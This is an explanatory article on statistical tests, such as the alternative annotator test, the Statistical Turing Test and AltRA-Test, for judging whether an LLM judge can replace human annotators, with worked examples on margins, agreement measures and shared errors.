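# Statistical procedures for deciding whether a model judge can replace human annotators

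## The two questions, and the two ways human labels go wrong

Researchers and companies increasingly use large language models to label, score or compare items that people used to assess by hand. A model might decide whether an answer is acceptable, which of two summaries is better, or how irregular a skin lesion looks in a photograph. A model used this way is called an "LLM-as-a-judge", or judge for short. Judges are fast and cheap but make mistakes, so careful users also have people label a small part of the items and compare the results. Often only a few people do this labeling. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study.

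A small human-labelled set can help answer two questions. The first is whether a model judge may stand in for a human annotator. A replacement test gives a yes-or-no answer. The best-known is the alternative annotator test, which compares the judge with each human annotator in turn. The second question is what the average human label would be if humans had labelled every item. This average is the estimand, the statistical term for the quantity a procedure estimates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates it by averaging many judge labels and correcting the result with the few human ones.

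*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) separates the question of whether a judge can replace annotators from statistical work on correcting estimates. A judge too unreliable to replace an annotator may still make an estimate more precise, because the correction uses human labels to measure and remove its average error. Passing a replacement test, meanwhile, doesn't rule out the judge shifting an average by a few points. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines do no statistical correction. They treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts.

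### Three labels for one answer

An item can have three labels. An annotator assigns the human label, Y, and the model assigns the judge label, F. The true label, Y*, is the correct one, if one exists. For example, whether a cited source supports a claim is a matter of fact. For irony or tone, there may be no correct label beyond what people think, and then Y is the only target available.

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers is acceptable, and that acceptability is a matter of fact. The team has 10,000 answers labeled only by the judge, and 200 more from the same source labeled by both the judge and humans. In truth, 60% of the answers are acceptable. The human annotators accept all of the acceptable answers, but they also wrongly accept a quarter of the unacceptable ones, and every annotator makes the same mistakes. The judge accepts 95% of the answers the humans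 accept and 20% of those they reject. For simplicity, assume the 95% rate is the same for answers the humans accept correctly and those they accept wrongly.

| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Y* | Y | How often the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | accept | accept | 95% |
| Bad, and fools every annotator | 0.10 | reject | accept | 95% |
| Bad, and every annotator sees it | 0.30 | reject | reject | 20% |

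The true rate is therefore 0.60 and the human rate 0.70. Measured against the human labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 (the share of positive items that it calls positive) and a specificity of 0.80 (the share of negative items that it calls negative), so its rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.725. The team sees F for every answer and Y for 200 of them, but never sees Y*.

### What accuracy, F1 and kappa leave open

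The obvious first step is to score the judge against the 200 human labels. Accuracy, the share of answers on which the judge and the humans agree, averages 0.905. The F1 score is 0.93. It combines precision (the share of the judge's acceptances that the humans also accept) with recall (the share of the humans' acceptances that the judge also accepts). Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. At these acceptance rates, the expected chance agreement is 0.59, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.77.

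No general rule sets how high these scores must be for a model to replace human annotators. As Calderon and colleagues ask, "is an F1 score of 0.6 sufficient?" A score is hard to judge without knowing what a human would get. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, a later replacement test, point out that individual annotators also depart from the majority label, so a human would not score perfectly either, and how far a human would fall short depends on the task. In the data of Calderon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed only 33% of the time when naming the relation between two associated words. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 38% of those items and passed the alternative annotator test. On comparisons of chatbot conversations, where human pairs agreed 66% of the time, it matched the majority on 68% and failed.

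Naively comparing the judge's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another makes the judge look better than it is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) averaged three annotations for each of 198 answers. The judge's ratings correlated with those averages at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual annotators. The likely reason, given in the paper, is that averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the judge had an easier target than the annotators did when compared with one another.

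An unbalanced mix of items can also inflate a judge's score. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of outputs are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% is right 89% of the time, even though it accepts three-quarters of the invalid outputs.

The scores fail on the estimation question for a simpler reason, which is that they count errors without recording their direction. The judge in the example disagrees with the humans on 9.5% of answers. Taking the human labels as correct, it wrongly accepts 6% and wrongly rejects 3.5%, so its acceptance rate is 2.5 points too high. With the same accuracy of 0.905, its rate would have been 0.795 if all its errors had been acceptances and 0.605 if they had all been rejections. A much less accurate judge would match the human rate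 exactly if its errors happened to balance.

### Tests for "good enough"

Clinical researchers have long had to decide whether a cheaper or gentler treatment can replace an established one. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes the designs they use. A superiority test assumes that two treatments do equally well and tests for evidence of a difference. An equivalence test looks for evidence that any difference is smaller than a chosen margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test looks only for evidence that the new treatment is not worse by more than the margin. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss the user agrees to accept, and *baymedr*, a description of software for such tests, advises setting it independently of the data.

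A superiority test that finds no significant difference does not establish equivalence, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that claimed equivalence, 59 of which based the claim on such a result.

A non-inferiority test is usually the right design for judges. Omar and colleagues reason that machine labels cost so much less than human ones that a small loss in quality can be acceptable, and that an equivalence test would reject a judge for being more consistent than the humans. They keep an equivalence version for studies of how human opinions vary, because an over-consistent judge would hide that variation.

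Any such test can make two kinds of error. It can pass a judge whose true loss is at least as large as the margin. The significance level, by convention 5%, caps the probability of that error. The test can also fail a judge whose loss is acceptable, and its power is the probability that it passes such a judge.

The 200 human labels show how far the two can pull apart. The annotators in the example never disagree with each other, so putting the judge in place of one of them costs 9.5 points of agreement. Say the team will accept a loss of up to 10 points. An exact binomial test at the 5% level then passes the judge only if it disagrees with the humans on at most 12 of the 200 answers. With a true disagreement rate of 9.5% that happens about one time in twenty, so a judge that meets the team's own standard nearly always fails. With a margin of 15 points the limit rises to 21 disagreements and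 the power to about 73%. (Real replacement tests compare judge and annotator in subtler ways, but the same trade between margin, sample size and power holds for them.)

A 95% confidence interval is a range built to contain the estimand in 95% of many repetitions of the study, and its coverage is how often it actually does. The team would get an interval of roughly 0.70 ± 0.06 from the 200 human labels alone, with coverage close to 95% for the human rate. The 10,000 judge labels alone would give a much narrower interval, about 0.725 ± 0.009, but intervals built this way would almost never contain 0.70. Collecting more judge labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Estimators that combine both kinds of label are designed to narrow the human-only interval while keeping its coverage.

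Axelsson stresses that a clinical non-inferiority trial needs a credible reference standard, because the case for the new treatment rests on the evidence for the old one. The same premise applies to annotation. He also warns of creep along a chain of such trials. In annotation, crowd workers may be non-inferior to experts, and a judge non-inferior to crowd workers, while the judge is still worse than the experts by more than the margin.

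### How far the annotators agree with each other

When no true labels are available, researchers usually judge the reference standard by inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives its general form as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned by chance. Suppose two annotators label ten answers. Both accept six, both reject two, and they disagree on the other two.

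- Observed disagreement: 2 of 10 answers, so Dₒ = 0.20.
- Expected disagreement: the 20 labels comprise 14 acceptances and 6 rejections, and two labels picked at random from them differ with probability (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), so Dₑ = 0.44.
- Alpha: 1 − 0.20/0.44 = 0.55.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here 80% raw agreement gives an alpha of only 0.55, because two people who both accept most answers would often agree by chance. For ordered labels, such as scores from 1 to 5, the formula can give small differences less weight than large ones.

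Across the 20 datasets of Omar and colleagues, human agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.01, for judging which of two synthetic voices sounds more natural, to 0.90, for judging how lonely the writer of a text is. They advise against testing for replacement when alpha is below 0.2, because the annotators then share too little signal for a judge to preserve.

High agreement is weaker evidence of correct labels than it appears, though. The annotators in the running example have an alpha of exactly 1 but are wrong about one answer in ten.

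### Noise, bias and shared error

That last case shows why it matters how human labels go wrong, as well as how often. Random noise consists of errors that are independent between annotators and unrelated to features of the item, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention. Taking the majority label from more annotators gradually removes it. If each annotator mislabels 10% of answers at random, the majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and the majority of five on 0.9%. With too few annotators, noise can still bias an estimate. If 60% of answers are acceptable, one such annotator would report 58%, because there are more good answers to mislabel than bad ones. This kind of error shows up as a low alpha.

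Systematic bias consists of errors that lean one way on a recognisable kind of item. The fooled annotators' errors are purely of this kind. Perhaps the bad answers that fool them are long and confident, with references that nobody clicks on. Whatever the feature is, five hundred annotators would give the same wrong label to the same tenth of the answers as three would, and the average would stay at 0.70. Alpha doesn't reveal the bias, because the annotators agree.

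A shared error is one that the humans and the judge both make. In the example, the judge accepts 95% of the bad answers that fool people, or about 950 of the 10,000. Comparing Y with F cannot reveal these errors, and accuracy, F1 and kappa all count them in the judge's favor as agreement. Omar and colleagues state that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the annotators.

Fine-tuning judges on human evaluations is one way such errors could arise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that these judges inherit the biases in the evaluations, and that human annotations may no longer be a reliable ground truth for assessing judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) extends the concern to tasks with no clear fact of the matter. People sometimes give answers without a settled opinion behind them, which survey researchers call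 non-attitudes, and a judge that reproduces these answers gets a high but meaningless agreement score. The paper recommends that validation studies separate "genuine shared assessment from shared invalidity". Only measurement can show how often people err in a systematic direction and how often judges err with them.

Both families of procedure use the human label, Y, as their reference. A replacement test passes a judge that holds up against Y, and a 95% interval has its stated coverage for an average of Y. The team in the example wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable, which is an average of Y*. It therefore needs to know what a guarantee about Y implies about the average of Y*.

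## Comparing the judge with each annotator in turn

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, leaves out one annotator at a time and scores both that annotator and the judge on how well they match the remaining annotators. The remaining annotators' labels stand in for the true label, Y*. Using the same labels for both scores avoids the unfairness of comparing the judge with averaged labels but the annotators only with each other. Calderon and colleagues published the test at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is meant for researchers who have at least three annotators, can get 50 to 100 items labeled, and want to decide whether to use the judge for the remaining items.

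### From labels to a verdict

The first step is to compute an alignment score for every item that the held-out annotator labeled. For categories, the score is the share of the other annotators who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the negative root-mean-square distance from the others' ratings, so that higher is better. For free text, it is the average similarity to what the others wrote. The judge's label gets a score in the same way.

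Suppose three people each accept or reject a chatbot's answer. The held-out annotator rejects it, while the other two and the judge accept it. The judge matches both of the other annotators and scores 1, while the held-out annotator matches neither and scores 0. If the other two had disagreed, any label would have matched exactly one of them, and both scores would have been 1/2. So with three annotators and two possible labels, the judge and the held-out annotator get different scores on an item only when they disagree with each other and the other two annotators agree.

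The second step turns scores into wins:

- W(judge) = 1 if the judge's score is at least as high as the annotator's, and 0 otherwise.
- W(annotator) = 1 if the annotator's score is at least as high as the judge's, and 0 otherwise.

A tie counts as a win for both. Averaging over the n items gives two "advantage probabilities", ρ(judge) and ρ(annotator), which add up to more than 1 whenever there are ties. The size of a win doesn't matter, so an item counts the same whether the judge's rating is half a point or three points further from the others than the annotator's.

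The third step is a paired t-test on the difference d = W(annotator) − W(judge). This is +1 when the annotator is strictly closer to the others, −1 when the judge is, and 0 for a tie. Its mean, d̄, is the annotator's net advantage. The null hypothesis is that the true advantage is at least ε, the non-inferiority margin, and the alternative is that it is smaller:

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of d. A large negative t is evidence that the annotator's advantage is below the margin. With fewer than 30 items, the t-test's assumptions may fail, so Calderon and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead.

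Repeating this for all m annotators gives m p-values, and with several tests the chance of a fluke grows. The fourth step therefore applies the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which works however the tests depend on each other. (They do depend on each other, since each annotator is part of the yardstick for the rest.) The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th one with

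(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

and finds the largest i for which the p-value is within its limit. The judge "beats" the annotators with the i smallest p-values. The share of annotators it beats is the winning rate, ω, and the judge passes if ω is at least 0.5. Researchers can set a stricter threshold when the stakes are high.

### A worked example

Take three annotators, 100 items and a margin of 0.1.

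| Held-out annotator | Judge closer | Annotator closer | Tied | d̄ | t | p | Limit | Beaten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 65 | −0.05 | −2.53 | 0.006 | 0.009 | yes |
| B | 18 | 15 | 67 | −0.03 | −2.25 | 0.013 | 0.018 | yes |
| C | 15 | 20 | 65 | +0.05 | −0.84 | 0.20 | 0.027 | no |

For annotator A, s is 0.59, so t = (−0.05 − 0.1) / 0.059, or about −2.5. The judge beats two of the three annotators, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes.

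Annotator C's row is the same as A's, but with the 20 and the 15 swapped. The judge is now five points worse than C. This difference is within the margin, but 100 items are too few to show that it is. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, t would be −2.68 and p about 0.004, so the judge would beat C as well. If all three annotators had C's proportions at 1,000 items, the judge would have a winning rate of 1 even though it matched the group less well than any of them did.

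This is how a non-inferiority test is supposed to work, but "the judge beats annotator C" then means only that C's advantage is smaller than ε, not that the judge is better.

To compare judges with each other, Calderon and colleagues use the average advantage probability, which is the mean of ρ(judge) over all annotators. In the table it is (0.85 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3, or 0.83. Unlike the winning rate, it doesn't depend on the margin, and it can take many more values. (With three annotators, ω can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.) They describe it as the probability that the judge's label is as good as or better than a random annotator's, and find it more interpretable than F1 or kappa. But it is easy to misread, because ties count in favor of both sides. The judge's 80% against C is not a lead, since C is as good as or better than the judge on 85% of items.

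### What the 5% does and does not control

The correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the judge's declared wins over annotators. A win is a mistake if the annotator's true advantage over the judge is at least ε. If every annotator has such an advantage, every win is a mistake, and the judge passes in at most 5% of studies.

In less extreme cases, the 5% doesn't limit how often the verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge is truly within the margin for only four annotators out of ten, and the study is large enough to detect all four. The right verdict is no, but a single mistaken win raises the winning rate to 0.5. Only one of the five wins is then a mistake, so this could happen in a quarter of studies while the average share of mistaken wins stayed at 5%. The correction is conservative, so wrong verdicts should be rarer than that, but the test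 doesn't guarantee a rate of 5% or less.

The test also allows for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of annotators. Each t-test has a standard error that shrinks as items are added, but the winning rate has no standard error. It describes only the annotators on the panel, so a researcher who wants to generalize to other annotators has to assume that the panel is typical. Suppose a judge would beat 40% of a large pool of annotators, whoever else was on the panel. Even with unlimited items, about 35% of random three-person panels would contain at least two annotators it beats, and the judge would pass with those panels.

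A failure is also ambiguous, because the judge may be too far behind the annotator or there may be too few items to tell. The shortage of items was severe in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning in which 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. To beat exactly half of them, the judge would have needed 144 p-values below about 0.004, each based on ten items. The paper calls the winning rate uninformative in this setting and relies on the advantage probability, which needs no test for each annotator. That was a reasonable choice, but it gave up the yes-or-no verdict that the alt-test was designed to give.

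Testing in several domains makes each comparison harder for the judge to win. With five domains and three annotators in each, Calderon and colleagues would correct all 15 p-values together and report the number of domains in which the judge passes. The limit for the smallest p-value then drops from 0.009 for a single domain to 0.001.

### Choosing the margin

As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled (trained workers or undergraduates, for example), and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They allow the judge the largest loss against experts because expert labels are expensive and sometimes unobtainable, so replacing them saves more. Unreliable annotators are also easy to beat, and a smaller margin compensates for that.

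The running example is as sensitive to the margin here as it was under the binomial test. If three annotators each labeled the 200 answers, the judge would be further from the group on 19 answers in a typical sample and never closer, which makes d̄ 0.095. With the same labels, the judge fails if the team describes its annotators as crowd workers (margin 0.1, t = −0.24) but beats all three if the team describes them as skilled (margin 0.15, t = −2.65).

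One objection is that the margin decides the verdict, and Calderon and colleagues' own results support this. They varied the margin for four judges across their ten datasets. Above 0.3, the judges passed everywhere except on one dataset of rated summaries and, for one judge, on a free-text task. Below 0.05, they failed on every dataset except one of restaurant reviews.

They reply that any margin can be valid if the researcher gives good reasons for it, such as the cost of annotation, the annotators' expertise, the harm a wrong label could do, and how much the study depends on the labels. They treat 0.05 to 0.3 as the effective range and the rule of thumb as guidance within it. They also ask researchers to report their reasons for the margin alongside inter-annotator agreement, so that readers can see what standard the judge had to meet.

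This usefully opens the choice to criticism, but the verdict still depends on it. All three recommended values lie in the range where verdicts change. Calderon and colleagues also based their guidelines partly on datasets they then used to report results, so those results aren't an independent check of the margins. The considerations can also conflict. In medicine, the expense of expert labels is a reason for a large margin, but the serious harm a wrong label can do is a reason for a small one. Readers would learn more from the smallest margin at which a judge passes than from a verdict at a single value.

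### How many items the test needs

A smaller margin requires more labels. Suppose the judge is exactly as good as the annotator, so the true advantage is zero, and s is about 0.6, as in the worked example. For an even chance of a p-value below 0.018 (the second limit for three annotators), the study needs about 40 items with a margin of 0.2 and about 160 with a margin of 0.1. It needs fewer if the judge is better than the annotator.

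Calderon and colleagues estimated how many items are needed on real data by repeatedly drawing three annotators and a random set of items, using the best judge for each dataset. With a margin of 0.2, most of these judges began to pass before 100 items, and half of them before 50. With a margin of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150. On three of the ten datasets, more items didn't help.

The winning rate changes with the size of the study. On a task of rating prompt quality, GPT-4o-mini had a winning rate of 0.92 when Calderon and colleagues used all 13 annotators and about 300 items for each. With three annotators and 100 items, its winning rate averaged 0.48, just below the threshold, while its advantage probability fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. Winning rates are therefore comparable only between studies of similar size.

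The paper also includes simulations in which the true labels were known. Each item had one of four labels, and the simulated annotators and judge replaced it with a random draw at a set rate. Annotator noise rates of 10% and 50% produced kappas of about 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. When the judge and annotators were equally noisy, the judge passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but did not pass at margins below 0.1. The judge could pass with no margin when its noise rate was more than 30 percentage points below the annotators' rate.

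When annotators disagree, the labels used to assess the judge are inconsistent, so the judge needs more items to pass the test. But disagreement also makes each annotator easier to beat, which a researcher could exploit by recruiting poor annotators. The problem gets worse when there are many categories, because the judge and the held-out annotator then often both miss the others' labels and tie. When agreement is low, Calderon and colleagues advise using a margin of 0.1 or less, annotating more items, and also reporting accuracy against the majority label. The simulated errors were all random noise, so these results don't show how the test behaves when annotators are systematically biased.

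### The ten-dataset study

Calderon and colleagues ran their main experiments on six models current in 2024 and now several generations old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The open models could not process images, so the two image tasks had only four judges. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

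| Dataset and task | Annotators | Margin | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: name the relation between two associated words | 8 crowd | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: assess emotional support given to queer teenagers | 4 expert | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench: pick the better of two conversations | 3 expert | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing: answer yes/no questions on climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
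| CEBaB-A: label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S: infer the star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval: rate summaries on four aspects | 3 expert | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts: rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion: score features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram: describe an abstract shape in free text | 50 crowd | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

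Judges passed in 25 of the 56 pairings. Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task, and Omar and colleagues found the same with models from 2026 and a different test.

GPT-4o's pass on WAX and failure on MT-Bench are odd given its accuracy on each, and odder still by the test's own measures. It had a higher advantage probability on MT-Bench (0.77 against 0.73) and a margin twice as large, but it beat none of the three annotators there and half of the eight on WAX. The small amount of data on MT-Bench may be part of the reason. The MT-Bench annotators labeled 82 items each on average, and each item had only about two annotators, so leaving one out usually left a single person's labels as the standard of comparison. WAX had 172 items per annotator and five or six annotators per item.

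Pooling different aspects of a task can also hide what a judge is good at. On Lesion, all four judges passed when rating the number of colors and whether the lesion had a bluish glow, but all four failed on asymmetry and border irregularity. On LGBTeen, five of the six judges passed when rating whether a reply was sensitive and open, but none passed when rating whether it recognized the writer's mental state. No judge passed on SummEval as a whole, but five of the six passed when rating coherence alone.

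For free text, the verdict also depends on how the researcher measures similarity. Calderon and colleagues used four embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, to measure similarity between the KiloGram descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash passed with two (winning rates of 0.66 and 0.62) and failed with the other two (0.42 and 0.32).

### When nearly every label is the same

Average advantage probability ranked judges much as accuracy or correlation did on the other datasets, but on SummEval the two rankings were inversely related. Mistral had the highest average advantage probability there, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones.

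Calderon and colleagues traced Mistral's score to one aspect, consistency, or whether the summary agrees with the source article. The annotators gave 89% of summaries the top rating of 5. Mistral gave it to 97%, while the GPT and Gemini judges gave it to between 18% and 39%. Mistral beat all three annotators on this aspect with a correlation of 0.10. When the prompts included four worked examples, the GPT and Gemini judges gave a 5 to between 66% and 84% of the summaries, and two of them averaged a winning rate above 0.5 on SummEval as a whole.

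Mistral matched the annotators' habits better than the other judges did, so its result could be seen as a success, but a program that printed "5" for every summary would also pass, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. That program could fall behind an annotator only on the 11% of summaries where the other annotators mostly gave a lower rating, and 11 points is well inside the margin of 20.

Their fix is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, excluding the held-out annotator's rating from the majority. Each majority label then carries the same total weight. Of 100 such summaries, 89 have a majority label of 5 on this aspect, seven have a 2, two have a 1 and two have a 3. After weighting, the program that always answers 5 could lose to an annotator on three-quarters of the total weight, so the annotator's advantage could reach 75 points instead of 11. But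 weighting also makes the estimate less precise. By the formula that Calderon and colleagues use for the effective sample size, the 100 weighted items carry about as much information as 14 ordinary ones. A researcher with a rare label that matters therefore needs a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more of the rare cases.

### A single expert as the yardstick

When only one trusted expert is available, Calderon and colleagues treat the expert's labels as correct and recruit several non-experts to compare with the judge. An item's alignment score is then 1 if a label matches the expert's and 0 if not (or minus the absolute difference, for ratings). The remaining steps stay the same. Researchers can use the result to decide whether to give the remaining items to the judge or to people like the non-experts. It can't show that the judge could replace the expert, and weak non-experts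 make the judge look better. Calderon and colleagues say that their procedure can't fully prevent researchers from exploiting this, and they rely on researchers to disclose who the annotators were.

The same variant works when the correct answers are known, as in an exam. The margin should then be zero, because the aim is to test whether the model outperforms people, not whether it is good enough for its price. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that scores 70 against three people who score 80, 80 and 20. It beats the human average of 60 but outperforms only one of the three people.

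If some annotators are more trustworthy than others, researchers can give them quality scores. An annotator with a high score then counts for more in the standard of comparison, and beating that annotator adds more to the judge's winning rate. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, researchers could use these weights, or a modified alignment score, to give minority opinions more influence.

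### The best possible judge

Calderon and colleagues call a judge optimal if its average advantage probability is 1, meaning that it never does worse than the held-out annotator on any item. They prove that always giving the annotators' majority label is optimal for categories, and that always giving their mean is optimal for ratings.

The proof for categories has two cases. If the held-out annotator gave the majority label, the judge gave the same label, so they tie. If the annotator gave a different label, that label had at most as many votes as the majority label. Leaving the annotator out removes one vote from the annotator's label and none from the majority label, so the judge matches strictly more of the remaining annotators than the held-out annotator does.

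For ratings, the proof relies on the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance to them. Suppose three annotators rate a summary 4, 4 and 5, and the judge gives the mean, 4.33. The judge's squared distances to the three ratings add up to 0.67, while those of the annotator who gave a 5 add up to 2. Leaving out that annotator's rating lowers the judge's total by 0.44 but doesn't change the annotator's, because their distance to their own rating is zero. A judge with the smaller total over all the ratings therefore also has the smaller total over the remaining ones.

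## Testing whether a mixed panel agrees as well as a human one

The alt-test compares the judge with each annotator separately. A second design treats the annotators as a panel. The researcher measures how well the human labels agree, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and measures agreement again. If the mixed panel agrees about as well as the human one, the judge can take an annotator's place.

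Suppose three people label every answer, any two of them disagree on 20% of answers, and chance alone would make them disagree on 44%. Alpha is then 0.55. Now suppose a judge that disagrees with a typical annotator on 22% of answers replaces one of the three people. Two of the panel's three pairs now include the judge, so the average disagreement becomes (20 + 22 + 22) / 3, or 21.3%. If the judge accepts and rejects in the same proportions as the people, the expected disagreement stays at 44% and alpha falls to 0.52. The analyst then has to test whether a fall of 0.03 is small enough, and whether it could be due to chance.

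Medical researchers make similar comparisons when they have no reference standard. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* compares how often two readers agree when both use the standard scan with how often they agree when one uses a simplified scan. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* uses a related index to compare the disagreement between software and people with the disagreement among people.

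### The Statistical Turing Test

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of the design the Statistical Turing Test (STT), after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. The STT checks whether a model judge can join a group of human annotators without noticeably changing how well the group agrees.

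The researcher needs two groups of annotators who labeled the same items. In the first group, the judge replaces one person at a time, producing one mixed panel per person. A bootstrap estimates how much alpha depends on the choice of items. It draws items at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes alpha for the human panel and every mixed panel on the same draw. The researcher repeats this a few hundred times and averages the alphas to get x₁ for the mixed panels and x₂ for the human panel.

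The second group of annotators supplies the margin. It is the difference between the two human groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction that the researcher chooses, such as 0.5 or 0.8. Two one-sided t-tests follow:

t = (x₁ − x₂ ± margin) / (s √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here, s is the pooled standard deviation of the bootstrap alphas, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of alphas in the two groups. One test measures the evidence that the mixed panels' alpha is no more than the margin below the human panels' alpha, and the other measures the evidence that it is no more than the margin above. The judge passes only if both p-values are below 0.05.

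He and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini on 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of ratings from 1 to 5, and on 100 statements about COVID-19 from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Crowd workers had rated the statements for truthfulness. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 19 | 43 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
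| Alpha, humans only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Larger p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to expressing preferences than to checking facts, which takes knowledge and evidence. That may be true, but these results are poor evidence for it, because on PolitiFact the model changed alpha by only 0.002 and random labels came closer to passing than the model did.

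One likely reason is that the margin varied across ten repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.030, almost as large as the margin itself. In some runs the two human groups probably agreed almost equally well, which left a margin near zero that hardly any judge could meet. Panel size also matters, because He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators. In a panel of 43, even a member who labels at random does little damage.

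Another problem with the t-tests is that their standard error shrinks as n₁ and n₂, the numbers of bootstrap draws, grow. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues raised the number of draws. More draws require only computing time, so a researcher could get a smaller p-value without labeling another item, and the 5% level loses its usual meaning.

### Why equivalence rejects a better judge

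A judge that makes fewer random errors than the annotators will match each of them more often than they match each other, which raises alpha. The judge fails an equivalence test if the rise exceeds the margin, and can also fail with a smaller rise if there is too little data to show that the rise is within the margin.

Omar and colleagues found such a case when they ran the STT on DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. Google's small open model Gemma-3-12B raised alpha from 0.20 to 0.22. It failed the STT (p = 0.08) but passed a version that kept only the test for a loss of agreement (p < 0.01).

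Extra consistency is a fault only in studies of how people differ, so it helps to report it separately. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sorts its best judges into "human-like" and "super-consistent" ones.

### AltRA-Test, step by step

Omar and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test with Resampled Annotations, or AltRA-Test, for studies that need a single good label per item. It is a non-inferiority test, so a judge that raises agreement can pass. All three authors of the alt-test are among its six authors. One repetition works as follows:

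1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement.
2. For each drawn item, draw k of its human labels without replacement. The default is k = 3.
3. Copy this panel and replace one label, chosen at random, with the judge's.
4. Compute alpha over all the human panels (R_h) and over all the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Compute the adjusted gap, R_m − R_h + ε, where ε is the margin.

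After about 300 repetitions, the researcher takes the 5% quantile of the adjusted gaps, which is the value that 5% of them fall below. The judge passes if this quantile is above zero, so the loss of agreement has to stay within the margin in about 95% of the repetitions. Here, more repetitions make the quantile more precise but don't make passing easier.

The researcher doesn't need to know who gave which label, because alpha depends only on which labels each item received and how common each label is overall. The alt-test and the STT do require this information, because the alt-test counts each annotator's wins across many items and the STT replaces all of one person's labels. Eleven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used didn't meet the older tests' requirements. In one collection of hate-speech ratings, 7,912 people had each labeled about six of the evaluated items.

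Because the test picks which label to replace at random, it compares the judge with a typical label from the pool. Annotators who label more items therefore have more influence on the standard, even if they are careless, and the result can't show which annotators the judge could replace.

### How much loss the margin allows

The margin grows with the humans' own disagreement:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

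The researcher chooses c, and the default of 0.1 lets the mixed panel disagree 10% more than the human one. The factor k_c / k adjusts for panel size, because one replaced label matters less in a larger panel. Here k_c is the panel size at which the researcher set c, normally 3.

The judge can disagree with people somewhat more than 10% more often than they disagree with each other, because one of the three pairs in the panel is still human. In the opening example R_h is 0.55, so the margin is about 0.045. The judge would reach this margin if it disagreed with people on 23% of answers, compared with the 20% on which people disagree with each other. This 15% increase is the same for any panel size if the judge uses the labels in the same proportions as the humans.

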